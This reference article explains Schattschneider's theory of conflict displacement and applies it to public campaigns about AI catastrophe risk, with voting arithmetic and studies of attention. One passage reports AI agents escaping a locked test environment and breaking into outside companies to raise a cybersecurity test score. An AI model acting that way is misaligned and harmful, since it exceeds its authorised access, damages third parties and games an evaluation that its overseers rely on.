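# Displacement of conflicts: what happens when a narrow policy issue reaches a mass audience

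## What Schattschneider meant by the displacement of conflicts

In political science, the displacement of conflicts occurs when one political fight replaces another as the one that decides who is on which side. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider set out the idea in the late 1950s. He argued that the greatest danger to any political cause comes from people fighting about something else, because a bigger conflict can draw away the cause's supporters and divide them between opposing sides.

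The idea applies to anyone who takes a specialist concern to a mass audience. A larger public can force a government to act, but its members bring their own loyalties and worries. Since 2023, researchers who fear AI catastrophe (harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death or loss of human control) have been trying to win such an audience, and by the autumn of 2026 their warnings had reached television news, state legislators and the UN Security Council.

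### Two texts, and what he claimed for them

Schattschneider (1892–1971) taught at Wesleyan University in Connecticut for thirty years and wrote about tariffs and parties before he wrote about conflict in general. He led the American Political Science Association from 1956 to 1957, and it still gives a prize in his name for the best doctoral dissertation on American government, according to its notice about one of the winners, *Jacob Grumbach* (2019).

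Schattschneider first made this argument in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the association in New York. He then reworked it, keeping many sentences word for word, into *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960), the fourth chapter of his book *The Semisovereign People*. The political scientist Peter Mair, in *Ruling the Void*, explained the title *The Semisovereign People* as a suggestion that control over political decisions might lie beyond the ordinary citizen's reach.

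In the book, Schattschneider argued against the view, held by many American political scientists of the time, that policy results from the balance among organised groups pressing government from every side. He thought the groups mostly represented business and the well-off, and that only parties, which need majorities, could bring in everybody else. *E. E. Schattschneider*, a chapter on the book in an Oxford handbook, treats it as a manifesto in defence of parties. The chapter identifies the book's main contribution as the idea that politicians and groups compete over which issues get a place on a crowded agenda.

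Schattschneider acknowledged to his audience in 1957 that a point of view "is not something that can be proved". People adopt one because it lets them see something they had missed and because its inner logic persuades them. He presented no data in the address, and his examples rarely run past a sentence. Adamany (1972), in *The Political Science of E. E. Schattschneider*, reports that Schattschneider judged his prose by how forceful it was when read aloud, and revised it after reading it to his wife. That helps explain why his claims are memorable and why some of his key words shift in meaning. Those words need more exact definitions before anyone can check the claims against events.

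### Scope and direction

Schattschneider thought that any modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, that only a few ever matter, and that politics largely consists of deciding which few. In the address he named four properties of a conflict and proposed that small changes in any of them can have large consequences.

The first two are intensity, or how strongly people feel involved, and visibility, or how much of the matter they can see. He thought American parties had organised themselves on the assumption that most people were indifferent, so even a slight rise in public feeling could be very disruptive. Druggists, bankers and importers watch the government closely because it works through them, while most other people see it from a distance. Governments take advantage of this with taxes that nobody notices paying, and he doubted that the government of his day could finance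 itself if all taxpayers were aware of what they were paying.

The third property, which Schattschneider placed last, is scope, meaning how many people, and which people, take part in a political fight. In his example, Tom and Dick are in conflict, and Harry intervenes. Schattschneider argued that this changes the conflict no matter what Harry does. If Harry backs Dick, it is two against one. If he just stands there with an opinion, Tom and Dick both have to think about winning him over. Each additional person who gets involved changes the conflict again.

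A fight consists of the few people at its center and the audience around them, and the audience usually decides the outcome. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, preserves the book's passages on this. Newcomers almost never divide evenly, so the losing side has a reason to seek outside help and the winning side has a reason to keep others out. In one passage's example, people in a village of 1,000 who take a dispute to the government of a state with 3.5 million inhabitants multiply its scope by 3,500.

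In the address, Schattschneider called the two tendencies the privatization and the socialization of conflict. People who want to keep a fight small appeal to free enterprise, privacy or local control, while those who want to enlarge it appeal to equality, justice or equal protection of the laws. He saw lobbying as part of the socialization of conflict, because it begins when the losers in a private quarrel find their position intolerable and turn to public authority.

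The direction of a conflict is separate from its scope and concerns the cleavage, the line that divides the two sides. To extend his example, when Harry joins Tom and Dick's quarrel over a fence, the odds change but the quarrel is still about the fence. If the village then starts to argue about whether to build a school, and Tom and Dick want one while Harry does not, the two enemies become allies without anyone joining or leaving. The fence matters less than it did, and Harry, who may have been Dick's best friend, is now on the other side. A change of scope alters who is likely to win a given fight, while a change of direction alters which fight it is and therefore who counts as having won.

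Schattschneider said that the direction of a cleavage affects its scope. When politics divides region against region, people inside each region suppress their own disagreements and fights stay local. When the division runs through the whole country, with people in every region on both sides, many more of them have a reason to take part. He saw both the direction and the scope change as American politics became national, and he gave as an example the migration of Black Americans, which had made race relations a national question.

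Schattschneider's claim is that changing a conflict's direction changes its scope. People about to seek a mass audience are interested in the reverse claim, that widening a fight tends to change what it is about. He supplied most of the material for this second claim but did not state it as a rule in the address. Each newcomer changes the conflict and brings other priorities, so a big enough crowd will probably contain many people who care more about some other fight. In one example recorded in the notes on the book, the Democratic Party grew enormously after 1932, and the new members were soon in conflict with the old party organisations. He observed there that the original participants may find the results of expansion extremely distasteful.

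### How one conflict subordinates another

Schattschneider gives his fuller account of displacement in the 1960 chapter. He begins with the point that conflict unites people as well as dividing them. A dispute that amounts to more than a brawl needs organised sides, and to organise a side, its leaders must get people to set aside their other disagreements. The sharper the fight becomes, the more completely each side must unite.

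Schattschneider then argued, using a diagram of lines crossing a circle, that cleavages are liable to be incompatible. A new line of division puts former friends on opposite sides, so politicians who want to exploit it have to play down the old one. The new conflict can dominate only if people subordinate the old one, forget it, stop being excited by it or come to think it irrelevant. He wrote that it is impossible to keep the old conflict while cultivating the new one, and so people must choose. His standard case is a party, which consists of groups that do not much like one another but stay united because they cannot win otherwise. Its members have to ask which battle they most want to win.

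The third step is that conflicts are unequal. The sociologist E. A. Ross thought that a society with many crossing divisions would be calm, because each division would soften the others. Schattschneider replied that Ross had tacitly assumed that all the divisions matter about equally, when people are more excited about some things than others. More intense conflicts are likely to displace less intense ones, so that what people want more "becomes the enemy of what they want less", and fewer conflicts can become important at any one time.

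The result is a second contest behind the visible one, which Schattschneider called the conflict of conflicts. While two sides fight along the existing line of division, those who benefit from that line defend it against those who would benefit from a different one. The current majority has every reason to keep fighting the same opponents over the same issues. The losers have a harder choice between continuing the old fight, at the risk of becoming a permanent and isolated minority, and dropping it to look for a new coalition.

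Schattschneider's warning about flank attacks is the part of his argument that bears most directly on single-issue campaigns. He wrote that a flank attack is the greatest hazard to any faction. Unlike a frontal attack, which comes from declared opponents who agree with the faction on what the fight is about, a flank attack comes from bigger, unrelated conflicts that compete for the same public's attention and loyalty. He compared it to a battle in which some of the troops turn at right angles and join their recent enemies against their recent comrades, leaving commanders who are slow to notice in possession of a deserted field. He called the force behind such attacks "the power of irrelevance" and thought nothing in politics was more catastrophic.

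Some flank attacks are deliberate. Schattschneider's examples include southern conservatives who used racial antagonism to keep poor whites in line, politicians who used the hostility between town and country to hold back the labour movement, and the revival of sectional feeling that split the Populists, the farmers' movement of the 1890s. In the address he also suggested that nationalism might be the dominant division of the modern world, shaping how every other conflict develops. But a war or a slump will also displace a campaign, even if nobody intends it to.

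Millions of attempts to start a conflict fail, and the chapter briefly gives four conditions that explain why some conflicts become dominant. The first two, intensity and visibility, also appear in the address, and together they let an issue blot out others. The third is a tie to parallel divides. An issue does better if the people on each side of it are already on the same sides of several other questions, because the alignment then picks up what he called hangers-on. The fourth is the amount of existing dissatisfaction with the current alignment, since people whose claims have lost out under it have an interest in a new one.

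The condition about parallel divides has long influenced research on European parties. Green-Pedersen and Little (2023) argue in *Understanding the Conflict of Conflicts* that newer cultural issues in Western Europe needed the old left-right divide to enter party competition. If they are right, an issue with no natural place on the main divide has poor prospects. It can either stay outside party politics, where few voters encounter it, or acquire a place on the divide and become part of the existing disputes between left and right.

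Schattschneider also remarked in both texts that a conclusive way to stop a conflict is to provide no arena for it, or to create no public agency with the power to act on it. Even a widespread and intense fear can then come to nothing, because there is no vote to hold and no office to lobby.

Schattschneider's argument relies mainly on intensity, but he gave no way to measure it apart from the outcome. If the only sign that one conflict was more intense is that it displaced the other, the claim that intense conflicts displace weaker ones cannot be proved false. A fair test has to measure how strongly people feel before the contest. His claim that nobody can keep an old conflict and cultivate a new one is easier to test, because a single clear case of a country sustaining both would count against it. The Oxford handbook chapter also faults the book for neglecting the media, a serious omission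 in a theory that depends on what people can see.

### Three forms of displacement

Schattschneider used "displacement of conflicts" for several outcomes. Sometimes he meant that a conflict disappears behind a larger one, sometimes that it continues with different people on each side, and sometimes that it turns into an argument about something else. The evidence for each would look different, so it helps to have separate names. The division into three is this reference's, not Schattschneider's. Suppose a campaign wants a law to stop companies from training the most capable AI models until they can show that they control them.

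*Crowding out* is displacement in which one issue draws the attention of the public and politicians away from another. For example, a war breaks out, the committee cancels its hearings on the bill, and reporters move to other work. The signs would be less news coverage of AI and fewer people naming it when pollsters ask about the country's most important problems.

*Capture* is displacement in which the issue stays prominent but people take sides on it according to another divide, such as party. The hearings still fill the room, but one party has adopted the bill and the other has denounced it, and the best predictor of a voter's opinion of it is how he voted at the last election. Overall concern in the polls might stay the same while the gap between the parties grows.

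*Change of remedy* is displacement in which the issue stays prominent but the public demands a different policy to address it. For example, people might be as alarmed about AI as campaigners hoped, but ask their representatives for compensation for lost jobs. This form is the easiest to miss because polls can show concern rising the whole time, which campaigners may mistake for success.

The forms can overlap, since a party that captures an issue will usually bring its own remedies. An issue can also fade without displacement, because somebody solved the problem or because the public lost interest without turning to another issue. A case in which the audience grew many times over while the two sides and the demand stayed the same would count against Schattschneider's argument.

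### How AI catastrophe reached a mass audience, 2023–2026

For years the possibility that advanced AI might kill very large numbers of people was a subject for a small circle of researchers and philosophers. Some of them then tried to reach a wider audience. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a shorter statement with more eminent signatories. Its single sentence placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured scientists, and the heads of the leading laboratories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

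The organisers openly wanted a bigger audience. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported a preamble in which they wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to overcome this. The people who announced it on the forum LessWrong, in *Statement on AI Extinction*, hoped to move the risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking extreme. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority* quotes Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". This closely fits the socialization of conflict, except that Schattschneider expected the losers of a private quarrel to call in the public, and here the heads of the companies building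 the technology helped to do it.

Attention was uneven after that. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that talk of doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had given way to talk of opportunity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he thought some of the earlier talk was exaggerated but that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. In October 2025, the signers of another statement had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and "strong public buy-in", which made the mass audience part of the demand.

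On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They had broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said that he had felt this breach "viscerally" and that it had led OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Critics could previously dismiss the danger as science fiction, but an actual breach with named victims made it far more visible.

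A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. They made a modest request, that the US government back an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause.

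The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a wire story that a local television station carried on its website, presented a request for the means to slow down as a call to slow down. This falls short of displacement, since the subject and the sides stayed the same, but it shows how quickly a careful demand can lose its qualifications as it reaches a larger public, in this case within a day.

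Elected politicians also appealed to the laboratories. On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, called the models' behaviour a "warning shot" in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). They urged the laboratories to work together and set a common pace until the problems of safety and control had been dealt with, and thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. This is a little awkward given the July letter, because the employees had appealed to the government and now lawmakers were appealing to the employers. No public body yet had the power to set the pace, and Schattschneider expected a conflict to stall in that situation.

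Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation among governments. On 23 September he and Altman briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. Altman had signed the one-sentence statement a little over three years earlier.

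## How a new dividing line produces a new majority

Any binding limit on the pace of AI development would need a majority in some legislature, and the size of that majority depends on what the legislators think they are voting about. Schattschneider illustrated the general point with drawings in his 1960 chapter. He drew the political world as a circle, crossed it with two lines, AB and CD, and then divided one imaginary electorate in four different ways. The people stay in the same place in every drawing, but moving the line changes their allies and opponents, the size of the two sides, the subject of the quarrel and the winner. He concluded that "he who determines what politics is about runs the country".

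If people fill the circle evenly and the dividing line passes through the centre, turning the line by 18 degrees puts a tenth of them on the other side. Turning it by 90 degrees puts half of them there, and everyone finds that half of their former allies are now opponents. The two sides stay equal in size at every angle, so turning the line changes who is on each side without giving either a majority. A new majority appears only when people cluster unevenly, as they do in any real electorate. Schattschneider's claim that small changes of direction can have large consequences is therefore true when the line sweeps across a crowded part of the circle, and much less so when it sweeps across an empty one.

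His own illustration was the writer Morton Hunt's account of the presidential election of 1856, when slavery was becoming the main question between the parties. The Irish and the Germans were both recent immigrants, and the Know-Nothings, an anti-immigrant party, detested them equally. A contest over immigration alone would have put the two groups on the same side. But the Irish became Democrats and almost all the Germans became Republicans.

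### An invented vote on AI limits

An invented example with 100 voters shows how a new dividing line can change the majority. There are two parties, D and R, and a bill that would limit the development of the most capable AI models.

| | Party D | Party R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs limits | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Opposes limits | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

If people divide over the issue, the line of cleavage runs between the table's rows and limits win by 65 to 35. If party D sponsors the bill, party R opposes it and everyone votes with their party, the line runs between the columns and the same bill loses by 45 to 55.

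A simple rule covers these two cases and everything between them. Give each person a position x on the issue, which is +1 for those who back limits and −1 for those who oppose them. Give each person a position p on party, which is +1 if their party supports the bill and −1 if it opposes the bill. A person then supports the bill when

(1 − s)x + s·p > 0

where s is the salience of party, a number from 0 to 1 for the weight that the person gives to party when choosing a side. The rest of the weight, 1 − s, goes to the issue. People whose party agrees with them vote the same way whatever s is. For the cross-pressured, who hold a view that differs from their own party's position, the two terms have opposite signs, and party prevails once s rises above one half.

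When D sponsors the bill, 50 of the 100 voters are cross-pressured: the 35 in R who back limits and the 15 in D who oppose them. Some people care more about party than others, so it is unlikely that all 50 will follow their party or that none will. Let q be the share who do. The bill loses 35q supporters from R and gains 15q reluctant ones from D, which leaves

65 − 35q + 15q = 65 − 20q

At q = 0.75 the vote is tied 50–50, and above that the bill loses its majority. The US Senate needs 60 votes to end debate on most bills. If the hundred voters are senators, the bill fails as soon as q exceeds 0.25, when about three-quarters of the cross-pressured still vote on the merits.

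Nobody in this example has changed their mind about AI. A pollster who asked about limits without mentioning a party would find 65 in favour both the day before the bill failed and the day after. Partial capture is therefore enough to defeat a popular measure, and ordinary polling on the issue will not detect it. This flank attack is also easy for opponents, who do not have to argue that AI is safe. They only need to get one party to come out against the bill and then remind people which party they belong to.

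The loss also depends on who sponsors the bill. If R sponsors it and D opposes it, the cross-pressured are the 30 backers of limits in D and the 20 opponents in R, so support is 65 − 10q. The bill keeps its majority even if everyone votes by party, and it falls short of 60 only when q exceeds 0.5. If both parties sponsor it, party voting can only add support, which is 65 + 35q. The differences among these three results do not depend on whether AI is dangerous.

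Using the same q for both groups of cross-pressured voters also overstates support for a D bill. If the 15 opponents in D ignore their party while a share q of the 35 supporters in R follow theirs, support is 65 − 35q. The bill then falls below 60 votes once q passes one-seventh, which is five of the 35 supporters in R, and loses its majority once q passes three-sevenths, or about 43 percent.

The rule can also account for strength of feeling. A lukewarm supporter of limits might have an x of 0.25, and a passionate one an x of 4. If their party opposes the bill, the lukewarm supporter sides with the party once s passes 0.2, and the passionate one does so only once s passes 0.8. A for-or-against poll can't distinguish broad but shallow support from deep support, but the shallow support is lost first when a party takes a position.

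### Riker and the art of changing the question

Some politicians change the dividing line on purpose. The political scientist William Riker coined the word heresthetic, from the Greek for choosing, to describe the art of arranging a choice so that one's own side wins. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) distinguished it from rhetoric, which converts people by argument. Heresthetic instead structures the situation so that people accept the outcome willingly. In the voting rule, rhetoric changes x, while heresthetic changes the other terms.

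Riker's case was the decision on how to choose the American president at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where each state's delegation cast one vote. Early in the summer the delegations voted 8–2 to have the national legislature elect the president. In September they rejected that method 8–2 and voted 9–2 to adopt the electoral college, the body of electors that still formally chooses the president.

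James Wilson and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania led the losers who brought about this reversal. They feared that a president elected by the legislature would depend on it, and they preferred election by the people. But by Riker's count, no more than about 14 to 20 of the 42 delegates then in Philadelphia ever approved of popular election, and it failed 1–9 in a direct vote in July.

They first tied a drawback to the method they disliked, election by the legislature. Many delegates worried that a president who wanted a second term would bargain with the legislators to get it. On 17 July Morris's side helped to strike out the ban on second terms, and James McClurg of Virginia then moved that the president should serve "during good behavior", which in practice meant for life. The motion lost 4–6, but it had drawn attention to the problem that election by the legislature led to either endless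 intrigue or something close to monarchy. James Madison, who voted for it, noted that many of its supporters probably wanted to alarm the other side. Riker calculated that at least six delegates must have voted against their real preference.

This won over some delegates but not enough, so Morris's side turned to a different dispute. The small states had just defeated the large ones over representation, winning equal votes in the Senate by 5–4 with one delegation divided. Morris, Wilson and Madison had opposed the small states to the end, but three days later they joined them behind a plan for electors appointed by the state legislatures, with one elector for each of the smallest states and only three for each of the largest. The plan passed 6–3 with one delegation divided. The alliance broke down within a week, when delegates from distant states complained about the cost of sending electors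 to the capital, and the convention voted 7–4 to return to election by the national legislature.

Then, on 24 August, John Rutledge of South Carolina, who supported election by the legislature, made the mistake of moving that the two houses vote together, which would let the more numerous House outvote the Senate. He won 7–4, but the small states now saw the method of choosing a president as a repeat of the fight over the Senate. Morris immediately proposed electors again, and the vote tied 4–4 with two delegations divided. The question went to a committee in which, by Riker's count, at least seven of the eleven members leaned toward Morris's position. Its plan gave the small states extra weight, let electors meet in their own states so they would not have to travel far, and involved the legislature only if no candidate had a majority. Riker thought election by the legislature would probably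 have survived if Rutledge had not made his motion.

The votes are on record, but the motives are largely Riker's reconstruction from Madison's notes. He suspected that Morris had planned the sequence in July "without chance of verification", and he acknowledged that one anecdote cannot establish a general rule. The setting also helped the schemers, because a few dozen men who met daily behind closed doors could count one another's votes. Nobody has that sort of control over a national audience, but the same kind of person tries this in both settings. Riker thought such inventions come from people who badly want to win and expect to lose. Shepsle (2003) built on his teacher Riker's work in *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)*.

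The same device works in a public legislature, most simply through an amendment to a bill. In the 1950s Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed denying federal school money to any place that defied the Supreme Court's ruling against segregation. According to *The Powell Amendment*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, he argued that schools built for a segregated system would be in the wrong places once desegregation came. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, records that the House added the amendment to a school construction bill on 5 July 1956 by 225 to 192. The bill then failed. The Harvard Crimson's *Powell's Amendments* later described the pattern as a familiar game in which no Southerner could vote for a bill once the amendment was in it. A Southern Democrat might still want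 new schools, but the amendment also made the bill about race, which divided him from its other supporters. Powell may have been entirely sincere, but an amendment like his splits a majority whatever its sponsor intends, and opponents of the bill can vote for the amendment solely to cause that split.

### How the American party line turned

In *Activists and Partisan Realignment in the United States* (2003), the political scientists Gary Miller and Norman Schofield applied similar reasoning to whole parties over many decades. They placed voters and candidates on a plane with one axis for economic policy and another for social questions such as race, and treated the contest between the parties as a line across it. They argued that the line moves because candidates and activists influence each other.

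In their account, candidates mainly want to win, and for that they need money and volunteers. Activists supply both, but only to candidates whose policies they like. A party's position therefore tends to stay close to its existing activists, even when more votes are available elsewhere. A losing candidate can try to outflank the opponent by appealing to people dissatisfied on the other axis. This brings in new activists and offends some of the old ones. After enough of these moves, the line dividing the two parties runs in a different direction.

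In 1960, when the parties divided mainly over economics, a white mill worker in Georgia who wanted higher pensions and racial segregation would have voted Democratic, and a factory owner in Connecticut who wanted low taxes and civil rights laws would have voted Republican. In 1964 the Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed the Civil Rights Act, which his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, had voted against. Over the following decades the dividing line shifted towards social issues, and the worker's opinions came to place him with the Republicans and the owner's with the Democrats, even if neither had changed his views. Kyle Saunders, a political scientist who has extended this picture to AI, draws the dividing line as a clock hand that made a quarter turn between 1960 and 2024, but warns that the angles are visual approximations, not estimates (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 18*).

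A party that wins a majority by changing the dividing line has to hold together supporters who still disagree on the old issues. For the Republicans, the old economic conflict became a conflict within the party. Schofield and Miller (2007), in *Elections and Activist Coalitions in the United States*, concluded that Republican success depends on balancing the opposed demands of economic and social conservatives.

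The account's assumptions about motives are a weak point. *Party Network Research, Factions, and the Next Agenda* observes that Miller and Schofield treat politicians as interested only in elections and activists as interested only in policy, and contrasts this with theories in which politicians have policy goals of their own. A senator who believes in limiting AI, or in not limiting it, may not move to the activists' position.

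It is also unclear how far the old conflict gave way. Layman, Carsey and colleagues, in *Activists and Conflict Extension in American Party Politics*, list Miller and Schofield among the scholars who argue that parties polarise on a new set of issues and converge on the old one. But Bafumi and Shapiro, in *A New Partisan Voter*, found that American partisanship was still about economics and had also come to include social, racial and religious questions. That finding is consistent with a dividing line that turns, because a diagonal line divides people on both the old and the new issues. But such a line is harder to reconcile with Schattschneider's claim that people cannot keep an old conflict while cultivating a new one.

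### Where the arithmetic fails

The voting rule assumes that each person's opinion, x, stays the same when a party takes a position. In practice, some of the 35 supporters of limits in R might change their minds about the bill after their leaders denounced it. The bill would then get fewer votes than 65 − 20q, and polls would show the drop in support. The evidence on parties and AI bears on how often opinions follow party cues in this way.

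The rule also allows only two sides. *Critical Elections and Political Realignments in the United States* (Schofield, Miller and Martin, 2003) compares the 1968 election, in which the segregationist George Wallace ran against Richard Nixon and Hubert Humphrey, with the three-way contest of 1856. In both years a divisive question cut across the existing parties, and some voters left both. A third candidate can reverse the result. Suppose that the invented electorate is choosing a president, and that the 35 supporters of limits in R leave to back their own candidate. D then wins with 45 votes, against 35 for the new candidate and 20 for R, although it would have lost to R alone by 45 to 55. The voters who left R because they wanted limits have decided the election, possibly in favour of a party that does nothing about limits.

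The example also leaves out turnout. Cross-pressured people often stay home instead of switching sides. If all 50 of them stay home when D sponsors the bill, it passes 30 to 20, a larger share of the votes cast than if half of them followed their party. Absences have the opposite effect in the Senate, where the 60 votes needed are a share of the whole membership, so an absent supporter counts the same as an opponent.

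For anyone seeking a mass audience, the example's most serious omission is that no new voters join the original hundred. Schattschneider's point about scope was that newcomers change the balance. Suppose half of the cross-pressured voters follow their party, so the D bill is winning 55–45, and then another hundred people with the same mix of opinions and party loyalties join. If the newcomers have thought little about AI and vote with their party, they split 45–55 and the total is a tie at 100 each. If they joined because AI frightens them and vote on that alone, they split 65–35 and the bill wins by 120 to 80. The newcomers hold the same opinions in both cases, and the result depends on which conflict brought them in.

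## Whether new conflicts push out old ones

In the invented vote on AI limits, each voter's weights on party and on the issue added up to one, so any extra weight on party came out of the weight on AI. Schattschneider similarly assumed that in whole societies, one conflict grows at the expense of others. Researchers have tested this by asking whether a new worry takes the public's attention away from an old one, and whether parties that begin to fight over a new issue stop fighting over their old ones. New issues seem to take attention from old ones, but people stay about as worried about the old ones as before. Since the 1970s, the American parties have added new fights without giving up the old ones.

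### How many issues the public can attend to

The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as the news media, and each arena has a "carrying capacity", a limit on the number of problems it can hold at once. A problem's success in one arena helps it in others. For example, a newspaper investigation can lead to a hearing, which gives newspapers more to write about. Attention to a problem stops growing when the arenas are full, when a rival problem takes the space, or when there is no fresh drama to keep people interested.

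Hudson's *Celebrity status* reproduces a later summary of the resulting hierarchy. A few problems achieve celebrity, and a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them alive. Most problems stay on the margins.

Hilgartner and Bosk also distinguished people's concern about problems that affect them directly from their "surplus compassion", an altruistic concern about everything else. The communication scholar Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, gave the example of an economic downturn, when people generally care less about international problems. Human extinction would affect everyone directly, but someone who thinks it remote will probably treat it like other distant problems and give it only the concern left over from immediate ones, such as paying the rent.

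Zhu turned the idea of limited room into a testable theory that competition among issues is zero-sum, meaning that one issue rises only if another falls. A network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes of news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of The New York Times usually held seven or eight. More channels and newsletters increased the volume of news, but he saw little evidence that they increased the number of issues covered. He thought the audience's limit mattered most. Even when interviewers let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

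His equation treats public concern as people moving between issues. With two issues, A and B, it comes to this:

change in concern about A = b × (news about A × concern about B) − c × (news about B × concern about A)

The right side of the equation uses the previous week's news and concern, and b and c are strengths to be estimated from the data. News about A shifts concern from B to A, and news about B shifts it back. Suppose b and c are equal, 30 percent of the public name the war as the country's main problem, 10 percent name the deficit, and each gets ten stories in a week. Concern about the deficit grows, because its stories can draw people from the 30 percent, while the war stories can draw only from the 10 percent. The shift stops only when the ratio of concern matches the ratio of coverage, so an issue with a third of the coverage drifts towards a third of the concern, however much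 it had at the start.

Zhu tested the equation on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, using 48 weeks of news and polls from June 1990 to April 1991. His predictions held for the deficit and the war. News about the deficit shifted people's concern from the war to the deficit, mostly around the federal government's shutdown in October 1990. War news had the opposite effect, first after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again as the American-led allies built up their forces. The two effects were about equally strong.

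News about the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession instead of displacing it. Zhu attributed this to reporters speculating about the damage to the economy. An issue can therefore gain from coverage of its rivals if journalists present it as a consequence of them. Zhu classed four of the six relationships between the issues as competitive, but only the two between the deficit and the war were statistically significant.

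There are other reasons for caution. Zhu had 16 polls, so at least 32 of his 48 weekly figures for public opinion are estimates for the weeks between them. He also acknowledged that his three issues accounted for only about 40 percent of the answers, and that a pattern in national averages may not hold for individuals. The pollsters asked people to name "the most important problem facing the country". Someone who answers "the war" usually can't also answer "the deficit", even if he worries about both, so the question itself creates some of the competition that Zhu found. Thirty years later he was less sure of the general rule. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022), a study of American public opinion from 1958 to 2020, described it as unsettled whether issues mainly compete or cooperate.

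### The finite pool of worry

People can stop reading about a danger and still think it is just as serious. The "finite pool of worry" is a psychological version of the zero-sum idea, in which concern about one threat falls as concern about another rises. Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment goes up and down. Work by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh on the 2008 recession seemed to support it, because people's doubts about climate change had grown along with their economic worries. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test.

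For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, with quotas to match the population. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, they asked 1,858 of them the same questions. Answers had not changed significantly on three of four measures of how serious climate change was. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", ratings fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans, but these changes were tiny too.

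They also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43 percent chose COVID-19 and 42 percent climate change. For the world as a whole, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent COVID-19.

Attention to climate change fell by more than half on Twitter in the UK, although the public thought the problem about as serious as before. Evensen and colleagues searched almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 percent in the following months.

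Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. They compared self-reported worry and attention with the volume of news and tweets about several threats, including terrorism and economic problems. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. A large American sample tracked over time confirmed this. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, and people's belief that the two were connected did not fully explain why. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. Weber co-authored this study and Whitmarsh the British one, so both helped test an idea that their own earlier work had supported.

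The British study measured how serious people thought climate change was, which is close to worry but not the same, and it recommended future work on feelings. Evidence from outside the pandemic is also less uniform. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

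It is also unclear how far the result applies to a newer fear such as AI catastrophe, which reached a mass audience only in 2023. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry over the preceding decade, because opinions settle as people become familiar with a subject. A war or recession might reduce worry about AI catastrophe, as the 2008 recession seemed to reduce worry about climate change when opinions on it were less settled.

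A campaign can still call on public support when people remain worried about its issue but give it less attention. However, committee hearings, front-page coverage and donations all depend on attention, and pollsters who ask only whether people are worried will miss the decline.

### Crossing conflicts and coinciding ones

Attention is scarce partly because time is limited. Parties face no comparable limit on how many things they can disagree about at once, so the argument about party alignment depends on whether conflicts interfere with one another.

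E. A. Ross thought that new conflicts push out old ones, and that this keeps a society calm. If a Catholic worker and a Protestant worker disagree over schools but strike together, each has reason not to treat the other purely as an enemy. In the passage that Schattschneider quoted in his 1957 address, Ross made one exception. It applies "when lines of cleavage coincide", and the conflicts then reinforce one another.

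Ross expected a new conflict to stay mild and to soften the old division a little. Schattschneider objected that conflicts are unequal, so he expected one to become dominant and the other to shrink. Ross's exception is that both conflicts can get sharper when the same people are on the same sides of each.

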